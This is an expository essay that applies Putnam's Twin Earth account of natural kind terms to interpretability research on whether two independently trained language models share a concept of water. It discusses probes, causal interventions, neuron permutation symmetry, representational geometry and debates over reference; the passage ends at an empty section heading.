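# Natural kind terms and whether different models learn the same concept

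## What it means for two models to have the same concept

A language model is a neural network trained on a large collection of documents to predict text. Suppose two companies each train one, using different documents and different random starting values, and both models can discuss water competently. Each can explain why pipes burst in winter and say what is wrong with a recipe that boils pasta without any liquid. Do the two models share a concept of water?

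Philosophers have long asked what it means for two people to have the same concept. "Water" is a natural kind term, meaning that it names a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only the interests of the people classifying. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam gave the best-known account of what such terms refer to and why. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, now ask the same question about models, with the advantage that they can record every number inside both.

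A concept here is whatever lets a model or a person treat different inputs as instances of one thing. This definition is deliberately easy to meet. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, ties concepts to abilities, so a network can have a concept without having a mind. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and add that it may have no natural description in human terms. On either account, both models plainly have some concept of water. We can't tell from their good answers whether they have the same one, because different computations can produce the same answers.

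### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations, and the pattern of activations for an input is the model's representation of that input at that layer. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so the field borrows much of its vocabulary from geometry.

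Within a layer, each neuron supplies one number. A network with a single layer of neurons between input and output computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where x is the input, wⱼ and bⱼ set what neuron *j* responds to, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and aⱼ sets how much the neuron contributes to the output. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Anyone can therefore shuffle the neurons, carry their weights along with them, and have the same function as before. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, point out that the usual training objective, including its penalty on large weights, takes the same value for every ordering, so training has no reason to prefer one. They also trained networks with only two hidden neurons many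 times over, and when they plotted the output weights from 10,000 saved networks, the main peak appeared twice, once for each ordering. So neuron 512 in one model has no more to do with neuron 512 in the other than two strangers who live at number 512 in different cities.

The problem is worse in a language model. Every layer adds its output to the model's main channel, which has no preferred axes. Barez and colleagues explain that one can rotate this whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the computation. Which direction counts as position 512 is therefore arbitrary, even within one model. Where neurons do have meaningful axes, many of them respond to several unrelated things.

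Researchers therefore often look for directions instead. A direction φ is an arrow in activation space, and the projection φ · h(x) measures how far the activations h(x) for an input x extend along it. If the projection is high for sentences about water and low for others, the direction may carry the concept of water. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions works well for some concepts and fails for others.

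Researchers usually find such a direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. They collect sentences that mention water and sentences that don't, record the activations for both at some layer, and fit the flat surface that best separates the two sets of activations. The probe's direction is perpendicular to that surface. Researchers can then perform a causal intervention, in which they change the activations, for instance by adding a multiple of the direction, run the rest of the model, and observe the output.

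Probes and interventions support different claims, and papers in the field often blur them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model refusing a harmful request. Let y be whether the model refuses and h its activations at some layer. A successful probe shows that p(y | h) differs from p(y), which means only that one can decode refusal from that layer. Something else in an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. An intervention compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal when the experimenter sets the activations to a new value h′. If the two differ, changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test, but this doesn't show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism. Similarly, successful probes for water in two models show only that information about water is available in both.

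### "Feature", vehicle and content

Researchers usually call what probes and similar methods pick out a "feature", but the word causes confusion. Joshi and colleagues list four meanings it can have in interpretability research: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned components), or a node in a circuit (a part of the model's computation that produces some behaviour). They use it for any subspace of a representation, meaningful or not.

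Some definitions of "feature" require more. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reserves the word for fundamental units that cannot be split into simpler factors. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect its expression. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the autoencoder sense and treats the relation between such units and human concepts as a question to investigate. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes how deep learning theorists instead define features through the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′; θ) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩, which compares how the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights θ.

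These definitions classify some cases differently. A probe direction that predicts talk of water but has no effect on the output is a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition but not under Barez and colleagues'. A unit that a finer analysis splits into "drinking water" and "sea water" is an autoencoder feature but not a fundamental unit. From here on, "feature" means a unit, direction or component inside a model that some method picks out and that responds to a recognisable property of inputs. Whether a feature affects anything, and whether it amounts to a concept, must be determined from evidence.

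That choice also settles a deeper ambiguity in the word "feature". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from two of the field's founding papers in which the word sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes to something in the picture, such as a dog's snout. The essay proposes a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what that state is about. If a river is drawn as a blue line on one map and a row of dashes on another, the two maps use different vehicles for the same content. A feature, as defined above, is a candidate vehicle, and water is a candidate content.

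There is no agreement on what gives a vehicle its content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) list several things that the content of a direction in activation space might depend on: the inputs that activate it, the outputs it helps to produce, the examples in training, its relations to other representations, or some mixture of these. Other theories hold that content depends on a match between the structure of the internal states and the structure of the domain they represent. Each option suggests a different test for whether two models represent the same thing.

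### Same reference, same structure, same mechanism

The claim that two models have the same concept can mean at least three things.

Two models can have the same concept in the sense that their concepts have the **same reference**, which means they are true of the same things in the world. Philosophers call the set of those things the concept's extension. Two models share a concept of water in this sense if both concepts are true of the same liquid, even if the models process it differently. This is hard to test, because two speakers can match internally and yet refer to different liquids, as in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Researchers also specify a concept for a probe by collecting examples, and Räz argues that examples leave open which concept they have specified. Where a person looking at a photograph picks out a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal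 bars. If all the planes in the sample are such tubes, the hypothesis that the network detects planes and the hypothesis that it detects tubes predict the same activations.

Having the same concept can mean that the concept has the **same structure** in both models, so that it stands in the same relations to neighbouring concepts. These relations may be geometric. For example, the models share some structure if the activations for "water" lie close to those for "ice" and far from those for "iron" in both. The relations may also be inferential, such as the link from being a cat to being an animal and usually having fur. Räz counts such links as part of a concept's meaning, in addition to its extension.

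Having the same concept can also mean having the **same mechanism**, where the two models produce and use the relevant features by the same computation. A full account of a mechanism includes which earlier features feed into a given feature, by what operation, and what the feature affects downstream.

Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak universality, the claim that separate models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, and strong universality, the claim that the representations themselves approach a common form. Despite these names, strong universality does not imply weak universality, because models can share representations without sharing algorithms, as a small example shows.

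In the XOR task, a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The function r(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁). Network B computes r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both have two neurons and always give the right answer. Network A+ is network A with a third neuron, 10·r(x₁ + x₂), that does not affect the output.

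| Input | Correct answer | Activations in A | Activations in B | Activations in A+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 10) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 10) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0, 20) |

A and B give the same answer on all four inputs, so their concepts have the same extension, at least in the thin sense that applies to toy models. But A computes the gap between the two numbers in each input, while B adds them and corrects for overshoot. On the input (½, ½), which lies outside the task, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. The geometry differs too, since A places the two inputs whose answer is 1 at right angles and B places them at the same point.

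A and A+ give the same output for every possible input, and they compute it with the same neurons. But the idle third neuron in A+ dominates its geometry. The two inputs that were at right angles in A point almost the same way in A+, with a cosine of 100/101, and the overall layout looks much more like B's. Someone who compared only geometry would wrongly pair A+ with B.

This happens in trained networks too. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron networks on XOR from random starting points. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families whose geometries are nearly uncorrelated with each other. They also showed that larger networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated geometries, and that networks that compute different functions can have highly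 correlated ones. Their explanation generalises the idle-neuron example. Many similarity measures rely on the table of inner products between activations. This table is a sum with one term per neuron, and a neuron adds its term whether or not the output depends on it.

It is less clear how much this should worry people who study large models. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues also identify conditions under which the solution with the smallest weights has only one possible geometry. Ordinary training pushes towards small weights, but it may not push hard enough. When Laurent and colleagues trained a 392-parameter image classifier with the standard penalty on large weights, its weights never reached even the minimum achievable by rescaling neurons alone. At the least, claims of similar geometry and claims of a shared mechanism need separate evidence.

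### Kinds in the world and kinds among networks

Water is a natural kind because samples of it share an underlying nature. We can ask whether a model's concept of water picks out that kind or only a bundle of typical properties, such as being clear and drinkable. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this question when it asks how networks could learn scientific natural kinds, and it cautions that human concepts may themselves be social conventions that don't capture natural kinds.

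We can also look for natural kinds across the population of networks. Curve detectors appear in many vision models, so perhaps "curve detector" names a kind of thing found in networks, much as "neuron" names a kind of thing found in brains. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is concerned with this sort of regularity when it connects the theory of natural kinds with the claim that, at sufficient scale, all neural systems develop universal concepts and mechanisms.

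Whether a concept refers to a natural kind is a separate question from whether the features that represent it form a natural kind among networks. Curve detectors might be a natural kind even though curves are hardly one, and water would remain a natural kind even if every model represented it differently. Unlike with water, researchers have to choose how to divide a network before they can ask what recurs across models. Sparse autoencoders do not settle how to divide it, since, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes, the features they find are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single correct division exists. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and if networks are like organisms in this respect, a type of feature could be a kind at one level of description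 and have no counterpart at another.

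## Putnam's account of natural kind terms

Before the 1970s, most philosophers of language assumed that people understand a word by grasping its meaning, and that this meaning determines what the word applies to. On this view, if "water" means something like "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain", then anything that fits this description is water. Putnam argued that words for natural kinds don't work like this. He gave a short version of the argument in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and a much longer one in 1975. The philosopher Saul Kripke independently reached closely related conclusions.

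Putnam's account partly corrected his own earlier views. Wikforss's *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* describes how, in 1962, Putnam contrasted words with a single criterion, such as "bachelor", with words such as "crow", whose meaning he took to be a cluster of associated properties. Putnam later recalled that he had also confidently published the view that a word's meaning is a set of rules, and then began to wonder what the rules could be for a word as common as "gold".

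### Two assumptions about meaning

The extension of a word can't be all there is to its meaning. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same things, but they obviously don't mean the same. Philosophers therefore distinguished a term's extension from its intension, which is roughly the concept that goes with it. Some took intensions to be mental. Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap took them to be abstract objects, so that different people could grasp the same one. Putnam thought that this dispute mattered little here, because on either view grasping an intension is a psychological state. Both sides accepted two assumptions:

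- Knowing the meaning of a word is a matter of being in a certain psychological state.
- The meaning of a word, in the sense of its intension, determines its extension.

"Psychological state" here means a narrow state, one that a person could be in regardless of what else exists. Being jealous of a neighbour is not narrow, because it requires a neighbour. But a person could be in the same frame of mind if the neighbour were a hallucination, so that frame of mind is narrow.

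Let S be a speaker's total narrow state, M the meaning that she attaches to a word, and E the word's extension when she uses it. Someone who knows that "water" means one thing is in a different state from someone who knows that it means another, so speakers with the same S must attach the same M. And if M determines E, they must also use the word with the same extension:

same S → same M → same E

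To refute the pair of assumptions, Putnam needs two speakers who match in S and differ in E.

### Twin Earth in 1750

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants even speak English. But the liquid that they call "water" is not H₂O. It has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, it fills the lakes and seas, and it falls as rain. Now set the date to 1750, before chemists on either planet had worked out the composition of their liquid. Oscar₁ lives on Earth, and Oscar₂ is his counterpart on Twin Earth. The argument runs as follows:

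1. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. When Oscar₁ says "water", the word is true of H₂O and not of XYZ.
3. When Oscar₂ says "water", the word is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
4. So two speakers can match in psychological state and differ in the extension of a word, and the two assumptions can't both be true.

Putnam stipulates premise 1 by giving the Oscars the same beliefs, feelings and interior monologue. The date matters because a modern Oscar₁ would probably believe that water is H₂O, and his counterpart would not. The Oscars can't be exact physical copies, because human bodies are mostly water, but the argument needs only matching minds. Putnam also has an example that avoids this problem. In it, molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is here, and the inhabitants make their pans from it and call it "aluminium". Ordinary cooks on the two planets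 could have the same thoughts about their pans, but the word would apply to different metals.

The argument depends most on premises 2 and 3, which someone could deny by saying that in 1750 "water" was true of both liquids on both planets, and that its extension shrank when chemists learned to tell them apart. Putnam imagines a spaceship crew from Earth who first report that Twin Earth has water, then retract the report after analysing the liquid. They wouldn't say that "water" had just changed its meaning. In Putnam's view, a speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made the same mistake as the crew, but couldn't have discovered it. This argument appeals to how people would use the word, and it needs support from an account of what they are doing when they use it.

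The argument shows that the two assumptions can't both be true, but not which one is false. The philosopher David Lewis kept the link between meaning and psychology. On his view, "water" has the same meaning on both planets and differs only in extension, much as "I" has one meaning but refers to a different person when each speaker uses it. Putnam instead kept the link between meaning and extension, and concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". He based this choice on an example about trees.

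### Elms, beeches and the people who can tell them apart

Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each is the same, that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he says "elm", the word is true of elms, and he is wrong if he calls a beech an elm. Since he has the same idea of both trees, that idea can't be what gives the two words different extensions, the sets of things they are true of.

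Some members of a linguistic community can recognise elms, and the rest rely on these people when they use the word. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. For example, some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can test whether a ring is really gold. All of them need the word "gold", but the wearers and sellers don't need to know how to test for it. Putnam conjectures that every linguistic community has words like this. He thinks many words are like a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas philosophers had thought of words as tools like a screwdriver, which one person can use alone.

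Twin Earth makes a different point from the elm case, because in 1750 the Oscars have no experts to rely on. Nobody then knew a description that would separate H₂O from XYZ, so the difference in what the Oscars refer to as "water" has to come from the liquids themselves. A philosopher who thinks that every word abbreviates a description can explain how "elm" refers by saying that botanists know the description, but she can't explain "water" in 1750 this way.

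The elm example does help Putnam choose between the two assumptions. If the meaning of a word depends only on the speaker's psychological state, then "elm" and "beech" have the same meaning in his own speech, which sounds wrong. He therefore counts the extension as part of the meaning. He acknowledges that this has an odd consequence. On this view, "beech" and the German word *Buche* are exact synonyms, but a bilingual speaker might understand both without knowing that they are synonyms.

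Putnam lets speakers rely on experts to identify members of a kind, but they must still know its stereotype, the features that their community conventionally associates with the kind. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger hasn't acquired the word "tiger". The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, although albino tigers are still tigers and the whole species could lose its stripes. How much speakers must know depends on the word and the community. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches, and Putnam imagines a people who would say that anyone who can't recognise an elm doesn't know the word for it.

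A speaker can have false beliefs of this sort about a kind and still refer to it. Putnam thought that pure gold is nearly white and that copper makes jewellery yellow, but pure gold is yellow. On his own account, he was still talking about gold despite the mistake.

Putnam proposes describing a word's meaning by listing four components. The entries for trees below apply this scheme to "elm" and "beech", since he admits he can't tell the two trees apart.

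| | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth | Putnam's "elm" | Putnam's "beech" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | mass noun | mass noun | count noun | count noun |
| General category | natural kind, liquid | natural kind, liquid | natural kind, tree | natural kind, tree |
| Stereotype | colourless, tasteless, thirst-quenching | colourless, tasteless, thirst-quenching | common, deciduous | common, deciduous |
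| Extension | H₂O, give or take impurities | XYZ, give or take impurities | elms | beeches |

Every row except the last describes what an individual speaker knows, while the last describes what the word is true of, whether or not the speaker knows it.

### Samples and the "same liquid" relation

If no description in the speaker's head fixes the extension of "water", something else must, and Putnam starts from how people teach the word. When a speaker points at a glass and says "this liquid is water", Putnam takes her to mean that a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the sample in the glass.

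This condition is defeasible, meaning that it holds only if the speaker is correct in assuming that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what she and others have called "water". If it turns out to contain gin, she stops using it as an example of water and relies on better samples, rather than concluding that gin is water.

The "same liquid" relation is also theoretical. Two things are the same liquid if both are liquids and they share their important physical properties. Finding out whether they do can take any amount of research, and even a confident answer may turn out to be wrong. But people can intend their word to cover whatever is the same liquid as their samples long before they know what that requires. This is why Putnam thinks Oscar₁'s word already excluded XYZ in 1750.

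A description can direct a learner to samples, as pointing does. "The clear liquid in the lakes" does this for water, but it doesn't define the word. If a little of that liquid had a different structure from the rest, it wouldn't be water, however well it fitted the description.

Putnam makes the idea precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Let W₁ be the actual world, in which the glass holds H₂O. Let W₂ be a world in which the same speaker points at the same glass and says the same words, but the glass and the lakes hold XYZ. She might be following either of two rules:

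(1) For every world W and every x in W: x is water ⇔ x is the same liquid as the sample in W.

(2) For every world W and every x in W: x is water ⇔ x is the same liquid as the sample in W₁.

Under rule (1), each world supplies its own sample, so XYZ is water in W₂, whereas rule (2) always takes the sample from the actual world, so XYZ is not water in any world. Putnam holds that speakers intend rule (2). The same-liquid relation must then hold between things in different worlds, but this is no stranger than saying that a woman might have been as tall as her brother actually is. He compares "water" to words such as "here" and "I", because it refers to whatever is the same liquid as the liquid around *here*.

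Kripke calls an expression rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible world in which it refers to anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since somebody else might have invented them. Rule (2) makes "water" rigid, so water is H₂O in every possible world, even though people had to discover this by experiment. We can imagine evidence that would convince us that water isn't H₂O. But if water is H₂O, then the XYZ that fills the lakes in another possible world isn't water.

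Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, thinks the main arguments of Kripke and Putnam show that natural kind terms aren't short for descriptions, but not that they are rigid. A robot could have all the familiar features of a tiger, so fitting the usual description isn't sufficient for being a tiger. It isn't necessary either, because a mass hallucination could have deceived everyone about what tigers look like. The word "tiger" is therefore not short for that description. But it might not refer to a single thing, a kind, in every possible world, as a rigid term would. It might just be true of many animals, and of different animals in different worlds. Showing rigidity requires a further premise about kinds, for instance that their members share an essence. Critics can attack that premise without disputing the case against descriptions.

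### Archimedes and the false gold

Putnam thinks that the extension of "gold" has hardly changed in two thousand years, and that the ancient Greek word *chrysos* was true of the same metal as our word "gold". Many people are drawn instead to the view that "gold" means whatever passes the tests for gold at the time, which would make the word's extension change whenever the tests improve.

Suppose that a piece of metal would have passed every test known to Archimedes, but a modern chemist can easily show that it isn't gold. Putnam says that Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, because he would have been claiming that it had the same underlying nature as normal pieces of gold, not just that it looked like gold. He would have been right if "gold" meant whatever passed the tests of his day.

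To show that we can fairly judge Archimedes by a theory he had never heard of, Putnam imagines us doing experiments in front of him. Since X isn't gold, it will behave differently from gold in some situations. It might separate into two metals when melted, conduct differently, or vaporise at another temperature. Archimedes could see this without knowing modern chemistry, and he would begin to suspect that X wasn't gold. If we then told him that X behaves differently because it has a different structure, Putnam thinks he would agree that it isn't gold, in which case we would be judging him by a standard he already accepted.

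In this argument, Putnam assumes that later theories often better describe the things that earlier theories were about. He says that anyone who rejects this assumption should stop talking about extensions and speak only of what people had good reason to assert at the time. He later turned against this kind of realism, partly because of an argument that one can permute what words refer to without changing whether any sentence is true.

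The argument also depends on a guess about what an ancient Greek would have said, and Putnam concedes that he can't be certain. McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism* cites some evidence against the guess from the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, who says Aristotle was content to call the liquid that condenses from heated wine "water", although it contained some alcohol. Lloyd thinks it anachronistic to call this an error, because Aristotle wasn't working with a notion of chemically pure substances. Putnam could fairly reply that nobody had shown Aristotle the condensate behaving unlike water, but then the claim about ancient speakers depends on historical facts that a thought experiment can't supply.

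### Jade, diseases and what counts as important

Putnam allowed that a natural kind term can cover things with different hidden structures. The word "jade", for example, applies to two minerals: jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. They have the same texture, and English speakers say that there are two kinds of jade. Putnam says that if both H₂O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, and the spaceship crew would have reported that Twin Earth has the XYZ kind. So his verdict on Twin Earth depends on our own samples of water being nearly all alike.

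According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), jade is not a natural kind, because two distinct minerals share the name. Putnam can accept this, since speakers may intend a word to name one kind when they have in fact applied it to two.

Diseases vary even more. Cases of tuberculosis turned out to share a cause, while cases of some other diseases shared only a cluster of symptoms, and in 1975 researchers were still arguing about which kind of disease multiple sclerosis was. When the samples share no hidden structure, Putnam says the term applies to whatever has enough of the superficial features, so a patient has the disease if she has enough of the symptoms. Something similar could have happened with the word "water", in the sense that people in 1750 couldn't have known whether their lakes held one kind of liquid or a jumble of unrelated ones. If the lakes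 had held a jumble, "water" would have applied to anything clear and drinkable enough. Actual water still couldn't have lacked a structure, because rule (2) excludes that.

Putnam also extended the account well beyond natural kinds. If pencils turned out to be organisms, he thinks we might say either that pencils are organisms or that there are no pencils. In the first case, we use "pencil" for whatever shares the nature of the things we call pencils. In the second, we use it as short for something like "artefact for writing with". Putnam thinks we mostly use names of artefacts in the first way. Koslicki would extend the account less far, because she finds it bizarre to suppose that "janitor" refers to whatever shares some undiscovered nature with actual janitors. Putnam agrees that a few words, such as "hunter", come close to having a plain definition, but he suspects there are not many.

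Even when the samples share a structure, something has to determine which shared properties matter. Putnam defines "same liquid" by agreement in *important* physical properties, and he says that importance is relative to interests. Normally the important property is composition. But "water" may mean chemically pure water in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another, and people who used XYZ as water might reasonably call it water. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, Putnam says that whether they were tigers would depend on the context.

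### One sample, many kinds

Suppose a speaker points at an echidna and introduces a word for its kind. The animal is an echidna, but it is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, and pointing at it doesn't reveal which of these kinds she is naming. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker names the sample *as* a member of one kind.

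Further samples only partly narrow down what the word means. If speakers apply the word to a female echidna and then to a male one, they rule out that it means "female echidna". But every echidna is a mammal, so no number of echidnas will rule out that it means "mammal". To rule that out, speakers must withhold the word from some other mammal, such as a dog. Appealing to what causes the speaker's experience doesn't obviously help either, because the animal that causes it is both an echidna and a mammal.

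Many philosophers have responded with a hybrid theory, on which samples and descriptions fix reference together. The speaker thinks of the sample under some category, such as "animal" or "liquid", which narrows down what she can be naming. The category also explains why she names nothing if she points at a shadow that she mistakes for an animal.

Putnam's account already contains part of this answer, since his speaker says "this *liquid* is water". But this means that some of what fixes reference is in the speaker's head after all. Putnam also regards "liquid" as a natural kind term and declines to analyse it, so the problem may return for that word. The argument against the two assumptions still holds, because Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ both think of their samples as liquids, and their words refer to different things because the samples differ. The hybrid theory doesn't supply the right level of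 detail, however. A glass of water is a sample of H₂O, of a hydrogen compound and of a liquid, and Putnam has to choose among these by relying on which properties are important.

### Whether interests undo the Twin Earth verdict

McDowell argues that this reliance on importance undermines what Putnam says about Twin Earth. By then, Putnam had moved away from Kripke. In 1980 he rejected the claim that water is H₂O in all possible worlds as far too strong, and by 1990 he thought it made no sense to ask what being water requires in every possible world. He kept a simpler test within the actual laws of nature, on which two samples are the same substance if and only if they obey the same laws. Composition matters because it explains why different substances obey different laws. But he still insisted that a scientist who found XYZ on another planet should say it wasn't water.

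McDowell objects that the discovery of XYZ would take away the reason for caring about composition. Physicists can calculate water's viscosity, specific heat, refractive index and much else from its molecular structure. The philosopher Erik Curiel points out that if a liquid with a quite different structure matched water in all of these properties, quantum mechanics would be wrong. Yet composition looks important because of the success of this physics. Putnam can't reply, as Kripke could, that composition is the essence of water regardless, because for Putnam composition matters only as far as it explains what interests us. McDowell suspects that we wouldn't know whether to call XYZ water, and that there might be no fact of the matter.

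This is a strong objection if XYZ matches water in every respect. But Putnam originally stipulated only that nobody could tell them apart at normal temperatures and pressures. XYZ might behave differently under extreme conditions, in which case it obeys different laws and counts as a different substance by Putnam's later test. The argument about 1750 requires only that nobody could tell the liquids apart at that time. The story about aluminium pans requires no invented chemistry, although in that case metallurgists help to fix what the words refer to.

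McDowell's further charge, that there is no single relation of being the same substance, is harder to answer. An engineer who models flow with the Navier–Stokes equations classifies fluids by quantities such as viscosity, so she counts liquid water and steam as different fluids, while a chemist counts them as the same substance. In the Standard Model of particle physics, water may not be a well-defined kind at all. Putnam accepted this sort of plurality in biology, where he thought descent from wolves is essential to dogs from an evolutionary biologist's point of view but not from a molecular biologist's. For water, he admitted that he needed a single notion of substance rather than one for each theory.

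McDowell suggests reading Putnam as saying that speakers may always have wanted to know which parts of a thing explain the behaviour they can see. For water those parts are molecules, which would explain why quarks are the wrong level. But this reading settles the matter by appeal to an interest, so it is a historical question whether Aristotle or Oscar₁ shared that interest.

### The chemistry of real water

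"Water is H₂O" is a simplification. Koslicki describes an early objection by the philosopher Eddy Zemach, who pointed out that people apply the word "water" to salt water, mineral water and heavy water, and once applied it to tears, urine and saliva. These liquids do not all have the same composition. Defenders of Putnam reply that speakers intend their words to match real divisions among substances, often get those divisions wrong at first, and revise their usage as they learn more.

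Even pure liquid water contains H₃O⁺ and OH⁻ ions as well as H₂O molecules, so purifying the water doesn't remove the difficulty. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, proposes that something is water if it is either an individual H₂O molecule or the substance that forms when such molecules come together and interact spontaneously. Joyce Havstad objects that this definition is too broad, because it would include any neon and fluorine that the molecules formed in a spontaneous nuclear reaction. Her own candidate definition has four alternative conditions, one of which covers ten or more arrangements of bonded molecules. McDowell reports that Havstad found she had to bring in chemists' aims, the details of their practice and accidents of history to say what belongs to a chemical kind.

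In *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms: Myth and Reality*, Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018) argue more generally that Kripke and Putnam's account depends on micro-essentialism, the view that a kind's microscopic structure makes it the kind that it is. They argue that this view is untenable, even in the weaker form on which each kind simply has some such essence for scientists to find. They also deny that theories on which kinds are clusters of properties can rescue the account.

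Putnam's account can accommodate some of this. A shifting population of molecules and ions is still a structure, and it distinguishes water from XYZ as well as a single formula does. *Meaning and Reference* says only that the extension of "water" consists of H₂O "or something like that". Havstad's point about aims and history is more damaging. Under rule (2), chemists only discover which liquids are the same as the sample. If they partly decide this, the sample doesn't fix the extension by itself, and whether "water" covered heavy water may have been an open question in 1750. But this doesn't restore the traditional picture, because nothing in Oscar₁'s head settled that question either.

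## What the concepts in a network refer to

Putnam's speakers live among the things they talk about. Oscar₁ drinks from the lakes, and a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can find somebody who can. A language model trained only on text has had no direct contact with water or trees, so we need to know whether its concepts refer to anything before we ask whether two models' concepts of water refer to the same liquid.

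We can ask whether the word "water" in a model's output refers to water. We can also ask what an internal state is about, such as a direction along which activations are high for sentences that mention water. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first question, and an answer to it may not apply to the second.

### Ants, Luke and the history of a word

Many people doubt that a model's words refer, because the model receives only strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on Kripke and Putnam to answer this argument. Suppose that ants at a picnic by chance trace a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved this,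 so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but the ants haven't said anything.

Suppose also that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel and false of Peano. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers to Peano because of its natural history, the causal and historical links that run from Peano, through a community's use of the name, to Luke. A model that learned from the same article and produced the same sentence would, like Luke, have no experience of Peano and no accurate information about him. The strings in its training text also have a history of people using them to refer to things, whether or not the model has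 access to that history.

This removes one reason for doubt, but it doesn't establish that models' words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that natural history may suffice, and they leave open whether the chain from Peano to the model is of the right kind. The main difficulty is whether models have the right intentions. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, the chain back to the emperor is broken. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some implicit intention like this may be necessary, although it can't require explicit thoughts about reference, since small children refer without having any. Luke has such an intention and ants do not, but Mandelkern and Linzen regard language models as a much harder case. *The Outputs of Large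 Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises this difficulty as an objection to their view. Externalism allows speakers to refer to a thing without knowing its nature, but it doesn't follow that they can refer without intending to defer to anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it competently, and most people would say that he can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person and we readily assume he has the intentions that are in dispute.

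Some views avoid the dispute. Mandelkern and Linzen mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's view that models don't belong to our speech community, but their words refer anyway because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Koch's argument that proper names and some other terms in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data through a mechanism that preserves reference.

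### Why water and not oxygen?

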